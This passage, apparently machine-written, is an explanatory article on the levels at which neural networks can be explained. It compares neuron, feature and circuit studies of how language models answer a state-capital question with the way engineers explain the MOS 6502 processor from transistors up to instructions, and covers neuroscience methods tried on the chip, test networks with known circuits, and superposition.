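# Levels of abstraction in explaining neural networks: neurons, circuits and whole systems, compared with how engineers explain a processor

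## The levels at which a neural network can be explained

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Engineers write a training procedure, which adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit its training data. Since no one writes the finished program, no one can look up how it works. Anyone explaining what it does must choose the parts or variables to describe it with, and leave out finer detail. That choice is a level of explanation. Researchers disagree about which level explains a network best, and many argue by comparison with a computer processor, which engineers explain without mentioning the quantum physics of its transistors.

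A single factual question shows how wide the choice of levels is. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model Anthropic released in October 2024, continues the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The text never mentions Texas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the same kind of question in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights.

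### How a transformer arrives at "Austin"

Both models are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector acts as a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers call it the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update in layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

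$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The attention part of the layer moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) part works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token it could produce next.

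Neurons sit inside the MLP. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinearity, a simple function such as "replace negative values with zero". The output is a single number, the neuron's activation:

$$a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

Each neuron also has a fixed output vector $v_i$ and adds $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream. The MLP's total contribution is the sum of these vectors plus a constant. A neuron can therefore be described by the input pattern it responds to and the direction in which it changes the residual stream. The same description applies to Llama 3, where each neuron multiplies two weighted sums after passing only one of them through the nonlinearity.

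In the usual account of how such a model recalls a fact, each part of the layer has its own job. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case in which a model completes a sentence about Michael Jordan with "basketball". An attention head, one of several units that make up the attention part, first carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLP layers at that position combine the two names and retrieve the sport, and another head carries the sport to the end of the sentence. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats the MLP layers as the main place of recall. This account does not hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports experiments that blocked different parts of models from several families. Recall depended mainly on early MLP layers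 in most GPT-type models and in Llama 3.1 8B, but on early attention layers in most Qwen models and in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

### One answer at eight levels

| Level | Description of the answer "Austin" |
|---|---|
| Physical hardware | Charge moves through the transistors of a graphics processor and its memory. |
| Floating-point arithmetic | The processor multiplies and adds billions of numbers of limited precision. |
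| Weights and neurons | A few hundred neurons have activations that contribute noticeably to the output. |
| Features | Internal representations of "Texas" and of "say a capital" become active. |
| Circuits | "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together raise "Austin". |
| Patterns over many neurons | The activity of a whole layer carries the information "Texas", whichever neurons contribute. |
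| Algorithm | Find the state that contains the city, then find that state's capital. |
| Beliefs and goals | The model knows that Austin is the capital of Texas and aims to complete the sentence correctly. |

Experiments support the middle rows. Arora and colleagues scored each neuron in Llama by its contribution to the most likely next tokens and kept 257. They picked 23 of these by hand, using another language model's short descriptions of what makes each neuron respond. The 23 fell into six groups, which they labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a chosen factor, the model's top prediction changed for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name another state's capital. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23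 changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

Lindsey and colleagues worked with features instead, because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A feature is a concept or property that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. The researchers trained a second network to imitate Haiku's MLP layers using 30 million features, each rarely active. They then drew a graph of how the active features influenced each other and the answer. Such a graph describes a circuit, which is a set of neurons or features, and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable step. Their graph contained both the two-step route through Texas and a shortcut that skipped the intermediate step.

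Since the graph came from the imitation, they tested it on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, as the graph predicted. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and collected the features for California. When they ran the original prompt with these in place of the Texas features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

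The two studies used different models and different units but found much the same groups. Some of that agreement comes from the method, because Arora and colleagues chose their 23 neurons by hand with the earlier result in mind. The interventions are better evidence, because neither team could choose how its model would respond.

The last rows of the table leave out the connections between neurons. Someone who studies patterns across many neurons looks for structure in their joint activity without tracing which connections produced it. The algorithm in the seventh row would describe a person using an atlas equally well.

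### Two meanings of "level"

The table mixes two relations between levels, size and abstraction. A transistor is part of a processor core, which is part of a chip; similarly, a neuron is part of a layer, which is part of a model. These levels differ in size. Abstraction relates two descriptions of the same thing, one of which leaves out more. For example, "Find the state, then its capital" is a less detailed description of what happens in the same circuit.

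Features don't fit well into levels defined by size. The features in a layer appear to share its neurons, so a feature, unlike an organ with its own cells, is not a larger component with its own neurons.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr set out the best-known scheme of levels of abstraction. The computational level describes what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it uses to turn inputs into outputs. The implementation level describes how those steps are physically carried out.

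He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain the scheme with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. It adds rather than multiplies because addition follows the rules a shop needs for a bill. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh, lists these rules: the rule of zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses. For a shop, they mean that buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not change the total, sorting them into separate piles does not change it either, and returning an item cancels its price. At the algorithmic level, the designer chooses a representation, such as decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and a procedure to go with it. For decimals, the procedure is to add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds 9. At the implementation level, an old register uses cogs and a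 new one uses wires and transistors.

A designer can replace cogs with transistors and still add by carrying digits. Marr gave a similar example from vision: a mathematical formula for filtering an image, a piece of retina that roughly carries it out, and a silicon chip built to do the same. He considered the three alike at the most general level of description. But he did not think the levels were fully independent. A system's materials hardly affect what it should compute, but the choice of algorithm depends on what the available machinery can do.

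### Where the neurons belong

Researchers who apply Marr's levels to neural networks disagree about which level the neurons belong to. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) assigns neurons, circuits and whole modules to the implementation level. It treats abstraction, physical scale and Marr's levels as separate distinctions, so the implementation level can contain several degrees of abstraction. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) also counts weights and activations as implementation, and links the computational level to experiments with prompts. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) instead places a network's internal processes and representations at the algorithmic level, and keeps the computational level for the abstract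 problems the network has to solve, such as those of logic or grammar. On a literal reading of Marr's question about physical realisation, the implementation level would consist of processors and memory chips, and would exclude the neurons.

Part of the trouble is that "neuron" means a physical cell in a brain but a number computed by a program in an artificial network. The same network can run on chips of quite different design and give the same results, apart from small differences in rounding. The working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) presents an older version of Marr's scheme, with four levels, that separates the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm from the hardware that realises them. Artificial neurons would fit among the mechanisms, with graphics processors below them as hardware.

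The comparison with chips depends on which part of a network corresponds to quantum physics in a chip. If it is the neurons, explaining a model by its neurons is like explaining a spreadsheet by its electrons. If it is the arithmetic and the hardware, neurons are closer to logic gates, which chip engineers discuss all the time, and the comparison gives no reason to skip them. Networks move easily between chips, which is a good reason to leave the hardware out of an explanation of the answer "Austin", but it does not settle whether one can leave out the neurons too.

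### What an explanation has to deliver

Sorting the levels under Marr's headings does not settle which one to use. Vilas and colleagues complain that researchers tend to pick a level arbitrarily, for instance because earlier studies used it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose treating the choice as a hypothesis and testing it against neighbouring levels. Someone who finds a neuron that responds to Texas should check whether the rest of the layer carries the same information without it. Someone who finds a pattern across the layer should check whether a few neurons are enough to produce the behaviour. These comparisons need a standard of success, and researchers want an explanation that predicts new behaviour, shows engineers what to change, and can be understood by a person.

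The circuit account of the Dallas question passed a narrow test of prediction. It implied that replacing Texas with California inside the model should make it name Sacramento, and Haiku did. There is less evidence for prediction across a wide range of scenarios, which is what He and colleagues have in mind. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present are the successes.

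Barez and colleagues warn that knowing a network's mechanism does not necessarily tell researchers what to change. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may take over its work, and an intervention that succeeds in one model may fail in another. Vilas and colleagues point to a case in which researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, yet intervening there did not edit the facts as expected. They suspect that the account gave a location but not the steps that happen there. Conversely, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that a description can allow control over a network in principle and still explain little about it.

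Holtzman and Tan argue that the only fully faithful explanation of an output is the complete graph of the computations behind it, and that such an explanation is useless. Arora and colleagues concede that even a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their six groups left out 234 of the 257 neurons they had traced. Barez and colleagues note that a network may use concepts for which people have no words, so moving to a higher level may not always help.

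Meeting all three demands at once is hard. Rerunning the arithmetic reproduces a model's output almost exactly and shows every number an engineer could change, but nobody can follow it. The explanation "The model knows that Austin is the capital of Texas" takes a second to understand and predicts the model's answer to many wordings of the question, but it doesn't show which of the eight billion weights to change if Texas moved its capital to Houston.

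## How engineers explain a processor without quantum physics

Engineers' explanations of a processor predict what the chip will do and show what to change, and most computer science students learn them. The MOS 6502, which went on sale in 1975, is small enough to follow from bottom to top. It powered the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip powered Atari's home game console. It has 3,510 transistors that act as switches. Small groups of transistors form logic gates, gates form an adder, the adder belongs to an arithmetic unit, and the arithmetic unit carries out instructions such as "add". *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes the 6502 as a chip that people understand at all of these levels.

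### From transistor to logic gate

A transistor in the 6502 has three terminals, and the voltage on one of them controls whether current can flow between the other two. Shirriff (2013), in *The 6502 CPU's overflow flag explained at the silicon level*, treats each transistor as a switch that closes when the controlling voltage is high and opens when it is low. Another 1,018 transistors on the chip serve as pull-ups. A pull-up works like a resistor between a wire and the positive supply, keeping the wire's voltage high unless a closed switch connects the wire to ground.

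Two switches and a pull-up make a logic gate, a circuit whose output follows a fixed rule. If the switches sit one after the other between the output wire and ground, current can reach ground only when both are closed. The output is therefore low when both inputs are high, and high otherwise. With 1 for high and 0 for low, this rule is NAND ("not and"). If the switches sit side by side, either one can pull the output low, and the rule is NOR ("not or").

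| Input A | Input B | NAND | NOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who designs with gates needs this table and the time the output takes to settle. They can ignore how the switches are arranged, and a gate built with another technology would work as well if it had the same table.

### Adding 3 and 6

In binary, 3 is 0011 and 6 is 0110. Adding them works as it does in decimal, except that a column carries when it reaches 2 instead of 10. Each column has up to three bits to add, one from each number and a carry from the column to its right. A circuit called a full adder adds the bits in one column and outputs a sum bit and a carry bit. Designers make a wider adder by connecting each carry output to the next stage's carry input. *Reverse-engineering the 8086's Arithmetic/Logic Unit from die photos* (2020) explains the full adder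 in a later Intel chip.

Designers can build a full adder from the two gates above. Let $a$ and $b$ be the bits in a column and $c$ the incoming carry. Let $n$ be the NAND of $a$ and $b$, and let $r$ be "$a$ or $b$", which is the NOR turned upside down. The sum bit $s$ and the outgoing carry $c'$ are then

$$s = (n \wedge r) \oplus c, \qquad c' = \bar{n} \vee (r \wedge c)$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or", a bar means "not", and $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two". The term $n \wedge r$ equals 1 when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1. The second formula produces a carry if both bits are 1, or if at least one is 1 and a carry has come in. For 3 and 6, the columns give:

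| Column | Bit of 3 | Bit of 6 | Carry in | Sum bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum bits, read from the eights column down to the ones, are 1001, which is 9. The 6502 works with eight bits at a time, so four more columns add zeros. The patent *Integrated circuit microprocessor with parallel binary adder having on-the-fly correction* describes an adder of this kind, with eight stages that each pass a carry to the next. The sum goes to a register called the accumulator. The patent's main invention is a set of extra gates that correct the sum when the two numbers are in a decimal code. VisualChips' *6502DecimalMode* lists a patented decimal mode among the 6502's selling points.

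The rule for the whole adder, that its output is the sum of its inputs, is much shorter than the description of its gates. It covers all 131,072 combinations of two eight-bit numbers and a carry, if the last carry counts as a ninth bit of the output.

### From adder to instruction

The arithmetic unit contains the adder and circuits for a few other operations, such as "and", "or" and shifting the bits one place to the right. The instruction that the chip has just fetched from memory sets the control lines, which select the operation. For a programmer, an instruction is the smallest unit. Three instructions are enough to add 3 and 6.

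| Bytes in memory (hexadecimal) | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Clear the carry | The carry bit becomes 0 |
| A9 03 | Load 3 | The accumulator becomes 3 |
| 69 06 | Add 6 with carry | The accumulator becomes 9 |

NIU's *MOS 6502 CPU*, a university teaching page, goes through the first of these step by step. The chip sends out the address held in its program counter, and the memory returns the byte 18. The chip copies this byte into its instruction register and adds one to the program counter. Its decoding circuits respond to 18 by setting the carry bit to 0.

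The third instruction uses the adder. The clock, a signal that alternates between two phases, controls the order of the steps, and NESdev Wiki's *6502 datapath* lists what happens in each phase. In the first phase, control lines connect the accumulator, which holds 3, and the incoming number 6 to the two inputs of the arithmetic unit. Another control line selects addition. In the second phase, an output register stores the result, 9. In the first phase of the next cycle, the 9 passes through the decimal correction gates, which leave it unchanged in binary mode, and into the accumulator. By then the chip has already started the next instruction.

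A programmer can ignore all of this. To write a game, they only need to know that the instruction adds a number and the carry to the accumulator.

### Why designers can ignore the exact voltages

Explaining instructions in terms of switches requires assuming that every wire is either high or low, which is false of every real chip. Real wires can take any voltage in between, and real components are slightly inaccurate. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* shows what goes wrong if designers do nothing about this, using a hypothetical machine that represents the brightness of each point in a picture by a voltage between 0 and 1 volt. One kind of block copies the voltage, and another inverts it. A picture that passes through several copying blocks and an even number of inverting ones should come out unchanged, but it comes out blurred. Each block outputs the right voltage plus a small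 error, and the next block cannot correct it because the wrong voltage is also a valid voltage for a slightly different picture. The errors add up, so a larger machine gives a worse picture.

Designers let each wire carry only one of two values and give each value a range of voltages. They leave a forbidden zone between the ranges, because with a single dividing line, a component would need great precision to classify a voltage close to it. They don't specify how a component responds to a voltage in the forbidden zone, and they design the circuit so that no component has to respond to one.

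They also set stricter limits for outputs than for inputs. Commodore Semiconductor Group's *NMOS 6500 Microprocessors* (1985), the data sheet for the 6502 and its relatives, gives these limits for the data pins:

| | As an output | As an input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ("low") | at most 0.4 V | up to 0.8 V |
| 1 ("high") | at least 2.4 V | from 2.0 V |

The gap between the output limit and the input limit is the noise margin:

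$$0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4\ \text{V for a 0}, \qquad 2.4 - 2.0 = 0.4\ \text{V for a 1}$$

MSOE's *Logic Levels*, a set of engineering slides, gives the same example with the same four figures. Suppose a component outputs a 0 at 0.3 volts, and interference from a neighbouring wire adds another 0.3. The next component receives 0.6 volts, which still counts as a 0. If it copies its input, it must output a 0 at no more than 0.4 volts, which removes the interference. Later components can do the same. In the picture machine, the extra 0.3 volts would have stayed in the signal to the end.

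A component that removes noise in this way has to amplify in the middle of its range. As the input changes by 1.2 volts between its two limits, the output has to change by at least 2.0 volts, about 1.7 times as much. At the two ends of the range, the output has to change more slowly than the input, or noise would grow there. Transistors can behave like this, but resistors, capacitors and inductors cannot, because their response is proportional throughout. EDN (1975), an electronics magazine that tested a sample 6502 in the year of its release, praised the sharp switching that the chip's pull-up transistors gave and found the chip quite tolerant of variations in the supply voltage.

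The figures in the data sheet apply at the chip's pins. Clock inputs and voltages inside the chip have different limits, but the principle is the same, and it works only if connected parts use compatible voltage ranges. The NASA Office of Logic Design describes a component whose clock input needed 3.5 volts, 70% of a 5-volt supply. Many newer parts output at most 3.3 volts, which is 0.2 volts too low for that input.

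Noise margins cover voltage but not timing. When an adder's inputs change, its output takes a moment to settle because carries have to pass from column to column. If all carries are 0 when 3 and 6 arrive, the output is at first 0101, or 5. When the carry from the twos column arrives, the output becomes 0001, or 1, and after one more carry it becomes 1001, or 9. A register that stored the output too early would store a wrong number. Designers therefore add up the delays along the slowest path and make the clock slow enough for the output to settle before any register stores it. The standard 6502 needs at least 1,000 nanoseconds per cycle.

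The clock also hides voltages that are neither high nor low. According to NESdev Wiki, the chip drives all its internal wires high during the second phase to prepare them. Other circuits often drive the same wires with data at that moment, which leaves the wires at an in-between voltage. The registers that hold numbers load from those wires only in the first phase, so they don't load the in-between voltage. The clock also has a minimum speed, which the data sheet sets at 50,000 cycles per second, because the chip holds some bits as electric charge that leaks away.

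With these rules in place, gates can be combined without limit. MIT OpenCourseWare shows why for circuits without loops. If each part accepts and outputs valid voltages, has a table of outputs for its inputs, and settles within a stated time, then the whole circuit does too. Its table and settling time follow from those of its parts. The designer can then treat the circuit as a single part, such as an adder, and ignore the gates inside it. This would not be safe if a small error in one gate's voltage could change the adder's answer.

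### Where quantum physics enters

Engineers produce the 0s and 1s of a chip by making voltage behave as if it had only two values. Voltage is continuous, at least on the scale that matters in a processor. The 0s and 1s are therefore unrelated to the discrete states of quantum physics, where some quantities, such as the spin of an electron, do have a fixed number of values.

Quantum physics is nevertheless essential to anyone who designs transistors. Classical physics cannot explain why silicon is a semiconductor, or why adding a trace of another element changes how well it conducts. Device engineers need to know both to make a transistor that switches at the right voltage. What they pass to circuit designers is a summary, in the form of equations that give the current through the transistor for any voltages on its terminals. For a large, simple transistor that is switched on, with a high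 enough voltage across it, the equation is roughly

$$I = \tfrac{k}{2}\,(V - V_T)^2$$

where $V$ is the controlling voltage, $V_T$ is the voltage at which the transistor begins to conduct, and $k$ depends on its shape and materials. Quantum physics helps to explain the values of $V_T$ and $k$. A circuit designer can take them from measurements. The designer uses the equation to check noise margins and delays, and someone who designs with gates drops the equation too and keeps only the table and the delay.

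Engineers do need quantum physics to answer some other questions about chips. Inside a transistor, a thin layer of insulator separates the controlling terminal from the silicon. If the layer is thin enough, electrons can cross it by tunnelling, a quantum effect with no classical counterpart. The layer in the 6502 was far too thick for this to matter. By the mid-2000s, manufacturers had thinned it to little more than a nanometre, and the leaking current had become a serious waste of power. They changed the insulating material so that they could make the layer thicker again without losing control of the transistor. Engineers need tunnelling to explain why those chips ran hot and why the new material helped, but not to explain why they added 3 and 6 correctly. Flash memory relies on tunnelling to move electrons through an insulator when it erases stored data.

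Engineers can explain some things about a chip without quantum physics, but not others. They can explain the adder this way because designers made it possible, with noise margins, amplifying gates and a clock slower than the transistors could manage. Neural network training isn't designed to produce anything like a noise margin, so the comparison can't rest only on the fact that chips are made of atoms and still have simple descriptions.

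### Neuroscience methods on the same chip

Because engineers know how the 6502 works, it is a good test for methods of finding out how things work. Jonas and Kording took the idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik. In his essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Lazebnik imagined biologists studying a radio the way they study cells. They would collect many identical radios, fire metal particles at them from close range, and record which damaged components go with which faults. Lazebnik's standard for understanding a radio was being able to fix one.

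Jonas and Kording chose a processor because a radio seemed too simple a stand-in for a brain. They used a simulation of the chip, accurate to the single transistor, which another team had built by dissolving the packaging of real chips and photographing the silicon. The simulated chip started up three Atari games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which the researchers treated as its behaviours. They then analysed the chip with standard methods of neuroscience. Researchers use many of the same methods on artificial networks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes neuroscientists and interpretability researchers as facing much the same problem of understanding a system with millions or billions of units that nobody designed to be easy to read.

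Jonas and Kording first analyzed the chip's wiring. They had a complete map of its connections, which neuroscientists hope one day to have for a brain. In the part of the chip around three registers, an algorithm that groups units by their connections found several "types" of transistor. One type stored bits, two mostly worked as inverters, and another controlled the movement of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. These groups reflect real differences in what the transistors do. But the chip has only one physical type of switching transistor, and the groups did not explain how the chip processes an instruction.

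Next, the researchers disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study damage to a brain. They forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. By this measure, all three games still worked in 1,565 cases and all three failed in 1,560. Two games failed in 200 cases, and only one failed in 186. A neuroscientist who found a cell that an animal needed for only one of three behaviours might conclude that the cell was specialised for it. The same reasoning would wrongly identify "Donkey Kong transistors" in the chip, whose designers had finished it years before anyone wrote the game.

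The adder above shows how such a transistor could come about. In the fours column, suppose the switch for the accumulator's bit in the NAND gate is stuck on, so the gate behaves as if that bit were always 1. When the accumulator holds 3 and the instruction adds 6, the chip gets 13 instead of 9. When the accumulator holds 6 and the instruction adds 3, the chip still gets 9, because the accumulator's bit in that column is already 1. A game that never adds a pair of numbers affected by the fault while starting up will run normally, and another will crash. The difference comes from the numbers in the two games, so the researcher learns almost nothing from it about what the transistor does.

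Jonas and Kording also recorded the chip's activity. They counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at a certain brightness, much as some cells in the visual system respond more to certain images. They knew from the chip's design that none of the five examples they present had a direct role in setting brightness. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, but a model that assumed transistors were independent did badly at predicting the activity of 64 of them together. Average activity in regions of the chip showed rhythms similar to those in brain recordings, though in the chip these rhythms are by-products of the computation.

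Two of the analyses got closer. One tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator and that the decoding circuits affect the status bits. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall*, and in *Donkey Kong* it wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. The other analysis compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six patterns. Some followed the two phases of the clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, all of which are important parts of the chip. But the researchers could match the patterns to these signals only because they already had a list of 25 signals to compare with.

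None of the methods revealed the adder. All three games use it, so comparing games does not single it out. A circuit is an adder because the number it outputs is the sum of the numbers it receives, and a researcher can see this only after working out which wires carry the bits of each number, and in what order. Brightness and regional averages lose this information. Most of the methods also described the chip at a single level, as a list of transistors or a handful of regions, whereas engineers explain it as parts within parts. Jonas and Kording concluded that more data would not have helped.

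### Would other experiments have found the adder?

According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some of the paper's first audience, at a 2015 workshop, said they had long had the same idea, while others called it an attack on a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the paper made explicit a view most thoughtful neuroscientists already held, that it is unclear whether current methods would ever show how the brain computes.

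One objection is that a game is a bad probe. Starting up *Donkey Kong*, with nobody playing, mixes many operations in an order the experimenters did not control, and it shows only a narrow range of what the chip can do. Jonas and Kording accept this, and write that the damage experiments would mean far more if the experimenters could also choose the instructions the chip was running. The stuck transistor in the adder supports their point. Someone who made the faulty chip do nothing but add, and tried every pair of numbers, would find that its answers were either right or exactly 4 too high. The wrong answers would occur whenever the fours bit was 0 in the accumulator and 1 in the other number. That is enough to locate the fault in one column and to guess that the circuit adds in binary. The work on Llama and state capitals was closer to this experiment than to the games, since its 50 questions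 all required the same two steps.

Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, argues that active experiments could recover the whole hierarchy. A researcher would set the voltages on one transistor to learn that it is a switch, then do the same with a handful of transistors to learn the truth tables of logic gates. The researcher would then study small circuits such as the adder, and finally use the map of connections to learn how the modules fit together. This looks right for a chip, but it requires that the transistors form such groups and that the researcher choose the correct group at each stage. Benster concedes that nobody knows whether the brain has modules that can be summarized this way, and the same doubt applies to trained networks.

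Others object to the comparison with a chip. In Science News, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls it "provocative, but misleading". A processor can run any program without changing its circuits, but learning changes a brain's connections, so in a brain "the software is the hardware". That would explain why a search for Donkey Kong transistors was bound to fail, since the game is in the memory and the researchers looked only at the processor. An artificial network is like a brain in this respect, because it stores what it has learned about Texas in the same weights it computes with. Looking there for units that respond to Texas is therefore at least reasonable.

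*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, uses this to explain why the methods failed. Engineers designed each level of a computer to hide its workings from the levels above and below. The people who designed the transistors weren't thinking about video games, so there is no reason to expect a transistor's activity to match anything on the screen. Training does not separate the work into levels this way; it adjusts all of a network's weights a little at a time, according to how well the whole network performs. The essay suggests that this ties the inner parts more closely to the things the network deals with, and notes that researchers find many interpretable units in networks and can steer behaviour through them.

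If that is right, the independence of levels that makes a processor easy for its designers to explain also makes it hard for an outsider to decipher. This is the essay's guess, and nobody in this debate has run the same set of experiments on a chip and a network and counted the successes. It does fit the results on both sides. It also limits what the 6502 can show about networks. Jonas and Kording saw little reason to expect their methods to work better on brains than on the chip, but later experience with networks gives some reason to expect it.

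That does not show that the individual methods are sound, though. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) reviews studies of whether highly selective units, which respond much more to some inputs than to others, matter more to a network's performance. They mattered far less than neuroscientists had tended to assume, and in some networks high selectivity was associated with worse performance. The transistors that responded strongly to brightness were misleading in the same way, because a unit can respond strongly to something and have little to do with how the system processes it.

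### Testing methods on networks with a known design

Lindsay considers artificial networks a better test for these methods than a processor, because their units do the same basic job as brain cells. Researchers can also record and change every unit. But nobody knows the right answer for a trained network in advance.

One way around this is to build a network from a known program. Tracr, a tool that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, compiles a short program, such as one that sorts a list or counts how often each token occurs, into weights that make a transformer carry it out step by step. Researchers then know which attention head or MLP layer performs each step and can check whether an interpretability method finds it, as they might check whether a method finds the adder in the 6502.

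Compiled networks, however, are unnaturally tidy. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own place in the residual stream. A method could succeed on them and fail on a network in which many concepts share the same neurons. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of test networks, reduces this problem by training transformers to implement known circuits. Each transformer is trained to give the right outputs and to respond correctly when internal values are swapped between two inputs. The training also penalises any influence from parts outside the intended circuit. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary trained network, and the circuits are still known, so InterpBench can use them to compare automatic methods of finding circuits. Such a comparison cannot show whether ordinary training produces circuits of this kind.

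Lindsay is also wary of known answers because researchers who know what they should find may steer the analysis towards it without noticing, and then credit the method. Test systems designed by people are also likely to contain the simple mechanisms people already expect. Lindsay would rather apply a method to a network that nobody understands, then test its explanation with new experiments that could prove it wrong. If the method found a mechanism nobody had thought of, and its predictions held, it would have passed a harder test than finding an adder its users already knew was there.

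## The view that single neurons are the right unit

A neuron, like a logic gate on a chip, has its own inputs and a single output. Researchers who wanted to break networks into parts started with neurons, but by 2023 most of them had moved on to other units. In 2026 several groups returned to neurons with better tools and newer models.

### Neurons for curves, cats and cars

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. They proposed to examine its neurons and connections one by one, as the first microscopists examined cells. Some neurons responded to curves, each to curves at a particular angle. When the researchers adjusted an image to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, curves appeared in the image. When they rotated a picture of a curve, one neuron's activation fell as that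 of the neuron for the next angle rose. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their account of how the neurons worked, and it behaved much like the original.

Another neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and the researchers could find no visual property that these shared. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they make connections hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 pairs of meanings.

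Olah and colleagues thought they had seen how polysemantic neurons arise. One neuron in InceptionV1 detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, it fed into several neurons that mainly detected dogs, rather than into another car neuron. They called this superposition and suggested that it saved neurons because cars and dogs could share them. A later layer could still separate the two, as long as they seldom appeared together.

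### Five concepts in two neurons

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. A small case shows how this could work. Two activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and five arrows in a plane can point in five evenly spaced directions, 72 degrees apart:

$$v_k = (\cos 72^\circ k,\ \sin 72^\circ k), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$$

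To store concept $k$, the network sets its two neurons to the coordinates of $v_k$. To check for concept $j$, a later layer computes $v_j \cdot v_k$, which is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The result is 1 for the stored concept, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A threshold of 0.5 therefore always identifies the stored concept.

The scheme fails when two concepts occur together. If the network adds the arrows for concepts 0 and 2, the check gives 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for concept 1, which is absent. More neurons reduce the problem, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a tiny Anthropic network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons, and so needed a scheme of this kind.

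Every neuron in such a network is polysemantic, but superposition is only one possible explanation for a polysemantic neuron like the cat-and-car neuron. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists others. For example, a network might have no more concepts than neurons and still represent them along directions that don't align with individual neurons.

### The turn away from neurons

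In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata recalls how bad the evidence from language models looked three years earlier. Anthropic researchers had graded the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

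*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives two further reasons why researchers gave up on neurons. Models seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Facts also seemed to depend on many neurons at once. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, and studied those features instead of the neurons.

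### Why a network's neurons are a special set of directions

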